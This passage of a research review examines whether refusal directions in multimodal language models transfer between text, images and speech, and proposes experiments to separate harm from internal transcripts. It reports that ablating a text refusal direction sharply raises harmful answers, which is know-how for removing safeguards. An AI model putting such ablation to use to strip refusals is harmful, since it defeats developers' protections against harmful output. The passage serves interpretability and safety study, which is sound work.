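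The result supports half of the third sense, but the direction contrasts text with images, explicit harm with implied harm, and refusal with compliance all at once, so any of these differences could account for its effect. A higher refusal score also can't show that the model understands why the combination is dangerous.

Xiao and colleagues then trained the direction further on 300 risky image-text requests and 217 harmless ones, so their final method's performance isn't evidence of transfer from text alone. The training did make the model more discriminating. On a benchmark of risky combinations, the share of Qwen3-VL 8B's replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, which the model could not have achieved by refusing everything. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, barely changed, but this is less informative because all 217 harmless training examples came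 from that test.

### Where the text method still has an effect

Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, measured which parts of multimodal models respond to ablation. They tested one vision-language model with harmful text and adversarial images. Ablating the text direction in its language model raised the share of harmful answers from 3.4% to 61.6%, while ablating a random direction gave 2.4%. The share did not change when they ablated directions fitted to harmful and harmless images, either at the projector or where the model merges image and text. Spoken requests showed the same contrast, in line with Foo and Lee's results.

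Han and colleagues also combined harmful text with a harmless image, and found that the effect depended on the text, not the image. The large increase therefore shows that refusal of harmful text still depends on the text direction when an image is present, but it is little evidence about refusal of visual harm. On a second set of prompts, chosen to check for visual harm, ablation in the language model raised harmful answers only from 3.0% to 15.0%. Ablation raised them by 2.0 points at the projector and 3.5 points at the encoder.

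The encoder may still contain information about harm despite the weak results outside the language model. Han and colleagues used different contrasts and ways of averaging over tokens at different sites, and a single direction may be a poor summary of what an encoder represents. They draw conclusions only about where this method has an effect. Their conclusion is compatible with sharing in the fourth sense, since the language model produces the refusal whatever the type of input. However, much of that sharing follows from how developers build these models.

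### Tests that could separate harm from internal text

Foo and Lee tested transfer both from text to speech and from speech to text, but the image studies mostly apply text directions to images. The reverse test would compute a direction from harmful and harmless images, each paired with the same neutral question, and ablate it while the model reads harmful text. A good direction may be hard to find, because the five models D'Incà and colleagues tested refused only 0.2% to 22.9% of unsafe images without steering. Choosing a direction by how much its ablation reduces refusals could fail when there are so few to reduce, as it did with Bashkir and Tajik prompts. If the direction then had no effect on text, it would be hard to tell whether the representation isn't shared or the direction was poorly chosen.

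The harmless images also need to match the harmful ones in objects, layout and colour. For example, a photograph of a hand holding a knife over vegetables could be paired with one of a hand holding a knife over a person. Alarming but harmless images, such as medical photographs and film scenes, would serve the same purpose as XSTest's safe prompts. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on written captions would help to show whether the probe detects anything beyond an internal caption.

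For speech, a test of non-verbal harm would use recordings with identical words. "Help me tell her I know where she lives" could be a joke between friends or a threat, depending on the speaker's voice. Any difference in the model's harm score would have to come from the sound. Current models may fail this test simply because they can't recognise the tone. In Billa's experiments, three open-weight speech models identified emotions in dialogue with 30% to 44% accuracy, below the 51% to 52% of two cascades that received only transcripts. Researchers should therefore first check that a probe can distinguish the two tones.

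Patching between modalities would test the fourth sense more directly. The tracing studies of vision-language models compare runs that differ in the text or the image, but don't swap one modality for the other. In the missing experiment, researchers could copy activations from a run on the written question "How do I kill a person?" into a run on a recording of "How do I kill a process?" Because speech and text take up different numbers of tokens, they would patch at the template tokens after the request, which are the same in both runs. They would then repeat the patch in the opposite direction.

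A patch after the final layer always succeeds, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which a patch works. If copying from text to speech causes refusal at about the same layer as copying from speech to speech, the later layers probably process both in the same way. Copying from a written "kill a process" to the spoken version is a control, because the request is harmless and any change in the output would come from the switch of modality. Even if the patch succeeds, the internal transcript could explain the result, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the recordings in which only the tone makes the request harmful.
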